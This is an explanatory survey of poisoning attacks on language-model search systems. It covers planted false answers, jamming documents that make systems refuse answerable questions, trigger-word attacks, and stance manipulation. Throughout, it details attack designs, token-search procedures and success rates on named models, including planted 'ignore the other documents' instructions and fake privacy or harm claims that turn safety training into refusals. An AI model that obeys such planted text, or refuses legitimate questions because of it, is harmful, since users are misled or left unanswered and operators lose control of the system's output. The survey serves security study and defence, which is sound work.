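# Opinion manipulation and jamming as goals of poisoning attacks on language-model search systems

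## How does planted text reach an answer, and what can it be for?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for those most relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a 2020 proposal by Facebook's AI research team. It spread largely because operators can supply recent or private information by adding documents instead of paying to retrain the model. The model also tends to invent less when it has a source. Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity work this way, as do many customer-service and office assistants.

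A language-model search system has three parts. The knowledge base is a collection of documents, either private or drawn from the web. The retriever scores those documents for relevance to a question and passes on the k highest-scoring ones, called the top k. The generator is the language model that writes the answer from the question and the retrieved documents.

The operator rarely controls everything in the knowledge base. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia page, post a review or put up a website, and an employee can add a page to the company wiki. A poisoned document is one that an attacker has added or altered to change the system's answers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Poisoning is the largest topic in the RAG security literature that Mu and colleagues sorted, accounting for 28.4% of it.

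### One question, five documents

Suppose a user asks "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", a stock example in this literature. Before any question arrives, the operator has cut the documents into passages and run each one through an embedding model. This model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The retriever now does the same to the question and measures how close it lies to each document. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, write the score of a document $T_i$ for a question $Q$ as

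$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big)$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the embedding models for questions and documents (often one and the same) and Sim is the measure of closeness. Sim is commonly either the dot product of the two vectors or their cosine, which is the dot product after both vectors have shrunk or grown to length one. The choice has some bearing on security. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found systems that use the dot product easier to attack, probably because an attacker can then raise the score through the length of the vector as well as its direction.

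The retriever ranks the knowledge base by this score and keeps the k highest, commonly five. Some systems run a second and finer model, a reranker, over a longer shortlist before the final cut. For the OpenAI question the five might be an encyclopedia entry, two news items and two passages about the company that never mention who runs it. The software pastes all five into a prompt together with the question and a standing instruction to answer from the supplied text. The generator then produces the answer

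$$\hat{A}=\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q,\,\mathcal{E}_k(Q;\mathcal{D})\big)$$

in which $\mathcal{D}$ is the knowledge base and $\mathcal{E}_k(Q;\mathcal{D})$ the five retrieved documents. One of the knowledge bases that Zou and colleagues attacked held 2,681,468 texts. Its size offers less protection than one might think, since the attacker has to win a place among five and can ignore the rest.

### The two conditions, and the standard attack

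A poisoned document has to meet two conditions described by Zou and colleagues. The retrieval condition is that it scores high enough to enter the top k for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that it then changes what the generator writes, even if other documents in the prompt contradict it. As a working test of the second condition, Zou and colleagues checked whether the generator gives the attacker's answer when the poisoned text is its only context. They reasoned that a text that passes this test is more likely to succeed alongside other documents too.

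These requirements can conflict. A document that only repeated the user's question would match it closely but would not change the answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each poisoned text from two pieces, $P = S \oplus I$, where $S$ gets the text retrieved, $I$ influences the generator and $\oplus$ joins them end to end. Many later attacks copy this design. Getting the text retrieved can be very easy. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) put the question itself at the front of the document. They reported that retrieval succeeded more than 97% of the time and that the document was never retrieved for unrelated questions. This method assumes that the attacker knows how the user will phrase the question.

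Zou and colleagues built the PoisonedRAG attack on these conditions, and most other attacks are compared with it. It tries to make the system give a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen, such as "Tim Cook" for the question above. Studies usually measure such attacks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the attacker reaches the goal by the study's own criterion. Zou and colleagues reported an ASR of 97% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using five poisoned texts per question, as many as a top-5 retriever passes to the model.

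Later tests found lower success rates. Zhang and colleagues measured 62% with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. They attributed the gap to the change of model, which was necessary because Google has withdrawn PaLM 2, the model used in the original experiments. When they added more texts stating the correct answer to the knowledge base, the rate fell to 11%. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) allowed the attacker only one document per question and tested more recent models. On 100 Natural Questions items, GPT-5.2 gave the planted answer 55% of the time and GPT-5.5 46%, compared with 33% for the older GPT-4o. The study counts any reply that contains the false answer, even if the reply rejects it, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. Even so, the figures give little reason to think that newer models are no longer vulnerable to the attack.

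### Goals other than a wrong answer

Planting a false fact is one of several goals an attacker might have. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) listed manipulated content and denial of service among the threats to models that read retrieved text. Later studies turned these broad categories into measurable goals.

An attacker may want to stop the system from answering a question that it would otherwise have answered. This is called jamming, and security researchers also classify it as denial of service. Shafran and colleagues give the examples of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, a person with a criminal record, and an employee who wants questions about customer complaints to go unanswered. In their attack, a single "blocker" document suppresses the answer to one chosen question.

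*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) widened the target from one question to every question containing a trigger, a word or name that causes the retriever to select the poisoned document. For one of its triggers, "LeBron James", the document should enter the top k results whenever the name occurs, whatever else the user asks, and stay out otherwise. A trigger can also be a family of terms. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack called BadRAG that gathers words associated with a topic; for "Republican", the list includes "Governor", "Red States" and "Pro-Life".

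Triggers can also serve a subtler purpose, which Chaudhari and colleagues call biased opinion. The system still answers questions about a named person or brand, but in terms that damage the target's reputation. An attacker can use much the same retrieval method to suppress answers or to smear a target, with a different second half in the planted document.

The attack in *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to move an answer to the attacker's chosen stance, for or against, on a contested question. Such a question, for example "Should abortion be legal?", has no generally accepted answer, and informed people disagree on it. Chen and colleagues consider this a deeper manipulation than the sentiment attacks in Phantom and BadRAG. That ranking is their own, but the distinction is useful. Sentiment is the tone an answer takes towards somebody, while stance is a position on a proposition,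 so an answer can describe a politician warmly and still oppose her bill.

Terminology varies between studies. According to the OECD, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. Jamming looks like a clear availability violation, but Chaudhari and colleagues class refusal as an integrity violation because the attack alters the system's output. Anyone searching for research on jamming therefore has to look under both "availability" and "integrity".

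### Three objectives in symbols

Zhang and colleagues formalised three of these goals for RAG Security Bench, their common test of 13 attacks and 7 defences. Here, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of targeted questions, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of planted texts, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}}=\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{P}$ is the poisoned knowledge base and $p_{\text{sys}}$ is the generator's system prompt. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

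In targeted poisoning the attacker picks a false answer $a_i$ for each question $q_i$ and chooses the planted texts so as to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q_i\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{1}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(p_{\text{sys}},q_i,\mathcal{E}_K(q_i,\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}})\big)=a_i\Big)$$

This is the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's answer, in other words the ASR. (Zhang and colleagues print the formula without its summation sign; the equivalent in PoisonedRAG has one.)

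Denial of service has the same form, with a single refusal $a$, such as "I don't know", in place of the individual false answers:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q_i\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{1}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(p_{\text{sys}},q_i,\mathcal{E}_K(q_i,\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}})\big)=a\Big)$$

Zhang and colleagues describe this goal as making the system unusable for general questions, but their formula covers only questions that the attacker has selected in advance, each with its own planted texts.

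Trigger-based denial of service drops the list of questions. The attacker picks a trigger $t$ and wants a refusal to any question $q^t$ that contains it, so the average runs over $\pi_{q^t}$, the distribution of such questions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^t\sim\pi_{q^t}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(p_{\text{sys}},q^t,\mathcal{E}_K(q^t,\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}})\big)=a\Big)\Big]$$

This is harder to achieve because the document must work on questions the attacker has never seen. When Zhang and colleagues re-ran BadRAG and Phantom, both performed worse than their published results.

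Stance is not among the three. Zhang and colleagues left FlippedRAG and a related attack out of the benchmark on the ground that their performance and evaluation depend too closely on the topics of the questions. Chen and colleagues do state the goal in symbols. With $\mathrm{S}(\cdot)$ for a classifier that reads off the stance of an answer, $S_o$ for the original stance and $S_t$ for the one the attacker wants, the poisoned system should satisfy

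$$\mathrm{S}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(q,RM_k(q)')\big)\rightarrow S_t,\qquad S_t\neq S_o$$

where $RM_k(q)'$ is the set of documents retrieved after the attack. One could average this over questions and get an expression much like the others. The awkward part is the classifier. Somebody has to decide which side a whole answer takes, and an answer can move part of the way, for instance from against to neutral. The omission has a practical price, since the benchmark's comparison of defences contains no result for stance.

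### Why these goals differ from a wrong answer

A user who doubts an answer, such as one saying that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, can look it up, but a refusal gives them nothing to look up. Shafran and colleagues point out that a refusal is neither correct nor incorrect, and that language models refuse so often in ordinary use that one more refusal raises no suspicion. The refusals they aimed for cite a lack of information, a risk of harm or a danger of spreading falsehoods, all of which users also meet when there is no attacker. An operator could find out whether the same system would have answered with a clean knowledge base by removing documents and asking again, but a user ordinarily cannot.

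On a contested question, the system still answers, and the answer may read well, but there is no accepted answer to compare it with. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes opinion the more serious target, because advanced models and fact-checking can repair factual errors. Recent models do not reliably repair them, however. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, one planted document that presented the false answer as a recent correction succeeded on 76% of Natural Questions items with GPT-5.5. The point about fact-checking still holds, because a reader can later identify a factual error, while a one-sided answer to "Should abortion be legal?" may contain no false sentence.

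### Poisoning and prompt injection

Prompt injection means inserting instructions into the text a language model processes, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. Greshake and colleagues coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for cases where the attacker puts the instructions in material the model retrieves, such as a web page or an email, and never interacts with the model directly. These attacks are possible because the model receives documents and instructions as one stretch of text, with no firm boundary between them.

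Researchers disagree about how indirect prompt injection relates to poisoning. Shafran and colleagues treat poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection with the added difficulty that the text must be retrieved. Zou and colleagues, and later Lu and colleagues, distinguish the two because the documents in their attacks contain false statements but no commands. Much of the disagreement goes away if "poisoning" refers to the route (text in the knowledge base) and "injection" refers to the content (an instruction). A false encyclopedia entry is then only poisoning. An instruction in text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat is only injection, and a planted document instructing the generator to refuse is both.

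The overlap is large, and planted instructions are often more effective than plain falsehoods. In Zhang and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, planted instructions produced the chosen wrong answer on 94% of questions, compared with 62% for PoisonedRAG's plain falsehoods. The ranking can change with the model, however. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that their instruction-style baseline beat single-document PoisonedRAG on GPT-5.2 (92% against 55%) but trailed it on DeepSeek-V4-flash (34% against 49%). Instructions are also more exposed to filtering, because a filter can look for commands in a document and a plain false statement contains none.

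### What the attacker knows

Studies describe attackers as black-box or white-box. A black-box attacker can at most query the system and read its replies. A white-box attacker also knows the internals of the retriever, the generator or both, and can calculate how each change of wording would affect the retriever's score or the generator's output. White-box access is plausible because many operators use models that anyone can download. Nvidia's ChatRTX, for example, ships with a public retriever by default.

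Researchers use the term "black-box" for quite different attackers. Zou and colleagues use it for one who never queries the system. Shafran and colleagues' attacker queries it repeatedly and adjusts the document based on the replies, and Chen and colleagues set no limit on the number of calls. The attackers also differ in what they know about the user's question.

| Study | Goal | Knows the internals? | Queries the target while preparing? | Knows the question? |
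|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Chosen wrong answer | Retriever, in the white-box version only | No | Yes |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | Chosen wrong answer | No | No | Yes, and the correct answer |
| Shafran and colleagues | Refusal on one question | No | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, word for word |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Refusal or negative sentiment on a trigger | Retriever and generator | Not needed | Only the trigger |
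| Chen and colleagues | Changed stance | No | Yes, without limit | Yes, the contested topic |

White-box attackers can also prepare documents on one model and use them against another. Chaudhari and colleagues prepared documents on open models, then used them against GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Nvidia's product without using those systems' internals. Jamming a single question rests on the demanding assumption that the attacker knows its exact wording. Shafran and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to standardised questionnaires and to systems with a fixed set of built-in queries, where an attacker could know the questions in advance.

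## How does one planted document stop a system from answering?

In the attack Shafran and colleagues describe, the attacker can add one document to the knowledge base and edit it as often as they like. The attacker cannot change or delete other documents and, in some settings, such as a company's store of customer feedback, cannot see them. They have black-box access, meaning they can query the system but do not know which retriever or generator it uses, how many documents the retriever passes on, or what probabilities the generator assigns to words.

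The business owner with bad reviews is in roughly this position, because they can post a review but can't remove the ones customers have written. Shafran and colleagues also mention people who want to hide facts from software that searches documents for a lawsuit or checks whether a firm complies with regulations.

The attack is limited to one document partly for realism, since a review site can spot a burst of similar reviews from new accounts. The limit also makes the task harder, because if the retriever passes on five documents, the other four are genuine, and the blocker document has to work even when one of them states the answer outright. In jamming, other people write most of the text the model reads, unlike in jailbreaking (trying to get forbidden content out of a chatbot), where the attacker usually writes most of it.

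### Three refusals to aim for

Shafran and colleagues aimed for three refusals, which cited too little information, possible harm or possible falsehood. Because these reasons for refusing are so common, the researchers consider jamming stealthier than planting a wrong answer.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*. They call explicit refusals easy to detect, and they built an attack that instead makes the system respond without answering the question. In their example, a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California". The system discusses the song at some length, reports invented conflicts between sources and never commits to an answer.

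Both views may be right, but for different observers. A user who sees a single refusal has little reason to suspect an attack, but an operator who keeps logs can count refusals and investigate why the system now refuses a question it answered last week.

### A document in two parts

A blocker document follows the two-part design of PoisonedRAG:

$$B = Q \oplus J$$

where $Q$ is the target question, copied word for word, and $J$ is the text that brings about the refusal. The copied question gets the blocker into the top five almost every time. The retriever even ranked it first for 82% of the items from Natural Questions and 50% of those from MS-MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web documents from the Bing search engine. The difficult part is $J$, and Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of making it.

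The simplest method is to plant an instruction to disregard the other documents and reply with the chosen refusal. The instruction needs no preparation and reads like normal English. However, it works only if the generator follows commands in retrieved documents, and researchers have put a lot of work into training models not to do this.

The second way is to have another language model write $J$. Shafran and colleagues took this method from PoisonedRAG and replaced the wrong answer with a refusal. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the question and the desired refusal, and asked for a text of about 30 words that would lead a model to answer the question with that refusal. The same model then tested the text, with up to ten attempts per question. The texts usually contain no command. One, for example, claims that a certain hotel's ownership is complicated and that the details are often not public.

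This method depends heavily on which model writes the planted document. When Shafran and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, the success rate fell by half on average. For a question about where a film was shot, Claude wrote an ordinary description of the film, and the system answered as before. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes declined to write the text.

The third way, a word-by-word search, is the study's main technical contribution. Strictly speaking, it works on tokens, the words and fragments of words from which language models build text. $J$ starts as a row of 50 identical placeholder tokens. The attacker's software then repeats four steps:

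1. It picks one of the 50 positions at random.
2. It makes 32 copies of $J$, each with a randomly drawn token in that position.
3. It puts each version into the knowledge base in turn, asks the system the target question and records the reply.
4. It keeps the version whose reply comes closest in meaning to the chosen refusal, which may be the old version.

To measure closeness, the software turns the replies and the refusal into vectors with an embedding model of the attacker's own. The choice in the last step is

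$$J_{\text{new}}=\underset{C}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f(\hat{A}_C),\,f(R)\big)$$

where $C$ runs over the old version and the 32 new ones, $\hat{A}_C$ is the system's reply when $Q \oplus C$ is in the knowledge base, $R$ is the chosen refusal and $f$ is the attacker's embedding model. The search ends after 1,000 rounds, after 100 rounds without a change, or as soon as a reply contains "I don't know".

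### Why the search needs no access to the model

White-box attackers often use gradients, which show how a small change to each token would affect the probability of the output they want. The word-by-word search instead tests each change on the system and keeps it if the reply moves closer to the refusal. It compares only text that any user of the system could read. The attacker uses an embedding model only to compare replies with the refusal, so it does not have to match the retriever's model.

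Comparing the meaning of each reply with that of a refusal lets the search detect progress long before the system refuses. A reply that answers the question but adds doubts about the sources is probably a little closer to a refusal than a confident reply, and the search can use that difference to choose what to try next. If the software recorded only whether the system had refused, nearly all early trials would count as equal failures.

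The measure is rough, though. In one case Llama-2-7B clearly failed to answer, but its long reply scored only 0.34 for similarity to the target refusal and 0.78 for similarity to the normal answer.

Shafran and colleagues also tested how much less effective the attack is when the attacker can't see the generator's probabilities. They adapted AutoDAN, a jailbreaking method that builds new candidate texts from earlier ones, and ran it on 20 questions with Llama-2-7B. With a score based on the generator's probabilities, it jammed 35% to 55% of the questions, depending on which refusal the attack targeted. With the similarity score, which needs only the replies, it jammed 35% to 50%. The word-by-word search jammed 30% to 45% in the same test. Twenty questions are too few to rank the methods precisely, but there is no sign in these results that access to the probabilities helps much.

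The attacker has to make up for missing knowledge by running many trials. A search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 trial documents for a single question. This was quick in the laboratory, where each round took 8 seconds for the smaller models, or about 21 minutes for an average search.

The attack would be much slower on a live system, because each trial means editing the planted document, waiting for the system to index the new version and asking again. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated the attack and counted 3,913 model calls per question. If a system took an hour to register each edit, that many trials in a row would last more than five months. The genuine documents, the prompt and the model would all have to stay much the same throughout. Shafran and colleagues leave attacks with few queries and attacks on changing knowledge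 bases to future research.

### Results on six open models

Shafran and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of their two collections, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. They tested two retrievers, GTR-base and Contriever, each of which gave the generator five documents per question. The generators were six open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3.1 8B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, and Mistral 7B. (B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.) They prompted the generator to use only the supplied documents and to reply "I don't know" if those documents did not contain enough information.

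A question counts as jammed if the system answered it from the clean knowledge base, rightly or wrongly, but failed to answer it once the blocker was in place. Shafran and colleagues used a judge model to determine whether a response counted as an answer. They reasonably left out questions that the system had not answered from the clean knowledge base, since an attacker has no need to jam those. This removed between 7 and 51 of every 100 questions, so some of the percentages are based on small numbers of questions.

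The word-by-word search jammed between 28% of the answerable questions, for Mistral on MS-MARCO, and 73%, for Llama-3.1 on Natural Questions. The 73% represents 36 of 49 questions, because 51 had dropped out. Llama-2-7B, which ranks highly on several safety benchmarks, was the most consistently vulnerable, with a rate between 58% and 72% for every combination of collection, retriever and refusal.

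The table compares the three methods with Contriever as the retriever. Each cell gives the lowest and the highest rate among the six models.

| Questions from | Excuse aimed for | Planted instruction | Text by another model | Word-by-word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Too little information | 73–87% | 20–53% | 34–67% |
| Natural Questions | Possible harm | 21–82% | 11–33% | 42–73% |
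| Natural Questions | Possible falsehood | 22–61% | 8–39% | 35–67% |
| MS-MARCO | Too little information | 56–79% | 21–49% | 38–65% |
| MS-MARCO | Possible harm | 16–65% | 11–22% | 31–63% |
| MS-MARCO | Possible falsehood | 18–47% | 10–28% | 34–60% |

Planted instructions worked best when they told the model to say it didn't know the answer. One likely reason is that the operator's own prompt already allowed that reply. The difference was clearest with Mistral. On the Natural Questions dataset, telling it to say it didn't know jammed 82% of questions, while telling it to cite possible harm jammed only 21%.

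The search's results varied much less across the three refusals. This may be partly because the search stopped whenever "I don't know" appeared, whichever refusal was the target, and any failure to answer counted as a success.

Text written by another model came last in most settings, and handwritten text did even worse. A single document claiming that all the material was private, an approach proposed for BadRAG, had no effect.

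### Is it the wording that does the work?

A blocker takes one of the five places in the prompt and can push out a useful document, but that loss explains only a small part of its effect. Shafran and colleagues tested this on 50 questions, excluding those that the system could not answer anyway. When the retriever passed on four genuine documents and no blocker, Llama-2-7B stopped answering 10% of the questions, Mistral 5% and Vicuna-7B none. With search-made blockers designed to make the model say it did not know, the figures were 66%, 47% and 39%.

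A planted document containing only the question stopped Llama-2-7B from answering 17% to 20% of the questions, compared with 7% to 10% for Mistral and none for Vicuna-7B. Perhaps a third of the apparent success against Llama-2-7B therefore required no search.

The blockers were also longer than necessary. With ten tokens in $J$ instead of 50, the rates were about the same. In the 50-token version, the search left 78% of the placeholders untouched, so it changed only about 11 tokens.

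Planting two blockers in the knowledge base instead of one weakened the attack. Its success rate fell from 66% to 44% on Llama-2-7B and from 47% to 22% on Mistral. The software had prepared each blocker separately, and Shafran and colleagues suspect that the two steer the model toward different replies. Each blocker worked about equally well on its own, which supports this explanation.

### Moving a blocker to another model

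An attacker could avoid thousands of trials on a live system by preparing the document on a private copy of the system that runs a different model. This would work only if the document transfers, meaning that it also jams a model it was not made for.

Blockers made by search transferred poorly between models. Shafran and colleagues tested the blockers made for each of the six models on the other five, using Natural Questions, and found success rates from 0% to 19%. They then tested the same blockers on eight larger or commercial models: Llama-3.1 70B and 405B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet. The highest rate was 13%, on GPT-4o mini, and most were below 10%.

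Even these low figures may overstate the attack's success. Llama-2-7B and Mistral stopped answering 5% to 10% of questions just because a useful document was missing, and the larger models had no comparable control. The tests also kept the retriever and knowledge base unchanged, which a real attacker could not rely on.

Shafran and colleagues attribute the poor transfer between models to the attacker's control of only a small part of the input. Jailbreaking prompts can transfer from one model to another, but in a jailbreak the attacker writes nearly everything the model reads. The researchers suggest that preparing a blocker on several models at once might improve transfer, but they did not test this.

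Shafran and colleagues ran the search directly on three commercial models, with ten questions each. It jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini (30%), one on GPT-4o (10%) and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash (30%). They call the results inconclusive. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

### What happens with newer models

A much larger test on newer models does exist. Li and colleagues ran the word-by-word search directly on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They used 200 questions from each of three collections: Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. They kept Contriever and five retrieved documents, aimed for the refusal that cites harm and repeated everything five times. (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues also ran a version of the search in 2026, but they adapted it to their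 own goal and used Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, so it says little about newer models.)

The search still works on newer models, but less often. Li and colleagues measured an average success rate of 30.4% across all nine models and three collections.

| Model | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 63.7% | 29.6% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.6% | 28.3% | 18.7% |
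| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 19.5% | 25.2% |

For comparison, the six models in the original study ranged from 42% to 73% on Natural Questions with the same retriever and the same refusal.

With GPT-5.2 as the generator, the retriever selected the blocker for 90% to 98% of the questions, but the model usually answered anyway, so retrieval is not what limits the attack. The random tokens are also easy to filter out. When Li and colleagues screened new documents with a prompt-injection detector, the average fell to 7.2%.

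The ranking of the three methods has also changed. Text written by another model was the weakest in 2024, but it now beats the search method on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues adapted AuthChain, an attack that plants one document made to look credible with a chain of evidence and signs of authority, to make the system refuse to answer. It jammed 26.1% of questions from Natural Questions, 36.1% from MS-MARCO and 58.5% from HotpotQA. A stronger writing model may partly explain the change, since GPT-5.2 wrote these texts and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the earlier ones.

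Newer models have evidently learnt to ignore some planted instructions but not others. MutedRAG plants a harmful request to make the generator refuse both that request and the user's question. On Natural Questions, it jammed 74.8% of questions with Llama-3-8B but only 5.6% with GPT-5.2. WDoS puts the instruction to refuse inside a safety warning specific to the question, and it jammed 87.7% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-5.2. It jammed only 25.0% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on MS-MARCO, largely because the retriever selected the document for only 36% and 16% of the questions. When the document did reach the prompt, GPT-5.2 refused more often than not.

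TabooRAG, an attack by Li and colleagues, needs no trials on the target system. A language model writes a document about the target question, describing an invented risk in answering it. For a question about someone's identity, the document might be a record of a court order protecting the person's name. The attacker tests drafts on their own small system until one produces a refusal, which takes about nine model calls per question, and then plants that draft in the target's knowledge base.

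With GPT-5.2 as the target, TabooRAG jammed 76.3% of questions from Natural Questions, 68.5% from MS-MARCO and 94.5% from HotpotQA. Documents tested only on Llama-3-8B also transferred well to GPT-5.2, jamming 83.3% of Natural Questions items. The weak transfer in the original study therefore seems to come from that study's search method and its random tokens, and gives no general protection against jamming.

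These figures come from the attack's developers, who used GPT-5.2 to write the documents and judge the replies, and also tested the attack on it. They attribute the transfer to the similar safety training that different companies give their models.

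## Can one document block many questions, and does safety training make it easier?

A single-question blocker document works only if the attacker knows how the user will phrase the question. An attacker who wants to stop an assistant from discussing a company can't predict every question about it. Researchers have extended the attack to cover many questions in two ways. One is to tie the planted document to a trigger, so that the system retrieves it when, and only when, a query contains a certain name. The other is to plant text that should make a safety-trained model refuse to answer, whatever the user has asked.

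### Tying a document to a name

Retrievers compare the meaning of whole texts, so repeating a name such as "Netflix" many times in a document is not enough to make it rank highly for questions containing that name. Chaudhari and colleagues, who built the Phantom attack, tried this with three triggers, and the document never reached the top five results.

They therefore search for a string of tokens that the retriever places close to questions with the trigger. The attacker collects ordinary questions on any subject and makes a second copy of each with the trigger added at the end. If $S(q,P)$ is the retriever's score of the planted text $P$ for a question $q$, and $t$ is the trigger, the search looks for the text that minimises

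$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[S(q_j,P)-S(q_j\oplus t,\,P)\Big]$$

The first term falls as the text moves away from the ordinary questions. The second, which has a minus sign, falls as the text moves closer to the same questions with the trigger added. Since the two versions of each question differ only in the trigger, the search favours text whose closeness to a question depends on the trigger and not on the rest of the question.

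The search method, HotFlip, works through the string one position at a time, using the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacement token would lower $L$ the most. Longer strings reach the top five much more often. For the trigger "Xbox", a 32-token string missed the top five for 82% of test questions, a 128-token string for 4%, and a 256-token string for none.

The attacker needs to prepare the text for the retriever the system uses, but does not need to see the system's documents. A text prepared for Contriever reached the top five results only 16% of the time on a fine-tuned version of Contriever, and never on two other retrievers, DPR and ANCE. But when Chaudhari and colleagues tested a text prepared with MS-MARCO questions on another dataset, Natural Questions, it reached the top five every time.

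Some names make poor triggers. A low $L$ means only that the planted text scores higher with the trigger than without it. The text must also beat the genuine documents. If $s_k(q)$ is the score of the last document that makes the top k, a perfect trigger document would satisfy

$$S(q,P)>s_k(q)\ \text{ with the trigger},\qquad S(q,P)<s_k(q)\ \text{ without it}$$

for every question. Such a document can exist only if the trigger shifts the question's vector far enough. Chaudhari and colleagues tried 198 words from MS-MARCO questions, and for roughly half of them the attack succeeded at most once. An attacker can partly predict which words will work by measuring how far apart the retriever places questions with and without the word. The high success rates for well-known brands therefore don't extend to any name an attacker might choose.

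### What the refusal rates include

The rest of the document is a short command telling the model to say it doesn't know. This command was enough to produce refusals on all four models that Chaudhari and colleagues tested. For some of Phantom's other goals, such as biased opinion, they had to add a further optimised string before certain models would comply. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the command was enough for refusal because the models already tend to decline when they are uncertain.

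The experiments used 25 questions per trigger, with Contriever as the retriever, and the results are averages over three runs. With the trigger "Netflix", the systems refused about 21 of the 25 questions when using Gemma-2B or Gemma-7B, about 23 with Llama-3-8B and about 24 with Vicuna-7B. The table gives the share of questions refused before and after the attack.

| Trigger | Gemma-2B | Vicuna-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
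|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 51% → 87% | 33% → 97% | 57% → 85% | 12% → 93% |
| iPhone | 52% → 93% | 13% → 88% | 49% → 80% | 7% → 75% |
| Spotify | 51% → 92% | 16% → 100% | 57% → 67% | 19% → 81% |

The two Gemma models refused about half the questions with no attacker present, but Chaudhari and colleagues count every refusal after the attack as a success. Shafran and colleagues left out questions that the clean system did not answer. If the models in Chaudhari and colleagues' tests kept refusing every question they had refused before, the attack blocked about 92% of the "Netflix" questions that Llama-3-8B would otherwise have answered. For Gemma-7B, the figure was about 66% for "Netflix" and 22% for "Spotify".

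The results for Vicuna-7B held in larger and different samples. With 75 questions instead of 25, the Netflix rate was 96%, and four triggers on Natural Questions and HotpotQA gave rates between 93% and 96%. Larger models were harder to jam. The same kind of document produced refusals on 51% to 68% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to 25% with GPT-4. Chaudhari and colleagues give no refusal rates without the attack for these two models, so the models may have refused some of these questions even without the document.

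### Telling the model that the documents are private

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BadRAG*, wanted to cover a whole topic, such as the Republican Party, and not just one name. Their retrieval objective resembles Phantom's but compares each triggered question with many ordinary ones at once. The attacker minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{e^{S(q\oplus t,\,P)}}{e^{S(q\oplus t,\,P)}+\sum_{i}e^{S(q_i,\,P)}}\right]$$

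The fraction approaches 1 when the planted text scores much higher for the triggered question than for all the ordinary questions $q_i$ together.

A topic has many trigger words, and the retriever may place questions about "Trump" and "Red States" too far apart for one text to match both. Preparing a separate text for each word solves this but fills the knowledge base with suspicious documents. Xue and colleagues found that the texts for some words were very similar, so they merged those. They report that with ten planted passages, the retriever selected the planted material for 98.2% of triggered questions.

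Xue and colleagues cause refusals by exploiting the model's training, an approach they call "Alignment as an Attack". According to Shafran and colleagues, the planted documents state that the context contains private information. A model trained to protect private data may then decline to use any of the context, even though the documents don't tell it to refuse. In Xue and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's refusal rate on the targeted questions rose from 0.01% to 74.6%.

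Shafran and colleagues got no effect from a single document of this kind, and they argue that the attacker must plant enough of them to make up most of what the retriever passes on. If they are right, privacy training only partly explains the 74.6%. A prompt full of planted passages has little room for genuine ones, so the model may also lack the facts it needs to answer. Xue and colleagues' ten passages made up 0.04% of the knowledge base, which implies that it held only about 25,000 texts. MS-MARCO has over 8 million, so planted passages there would compete with many more texts.

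### A harmful request in the knowledge base

The MutedRAG attack relies more explicitly on safety training. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) plant a request that nearly every commercial model refuses, such as asking for instructions on building a bomb. They draw these requests at random from a public list of 100. If the generator refuses the planted request, it may also leave the user's harmless question unanswered.

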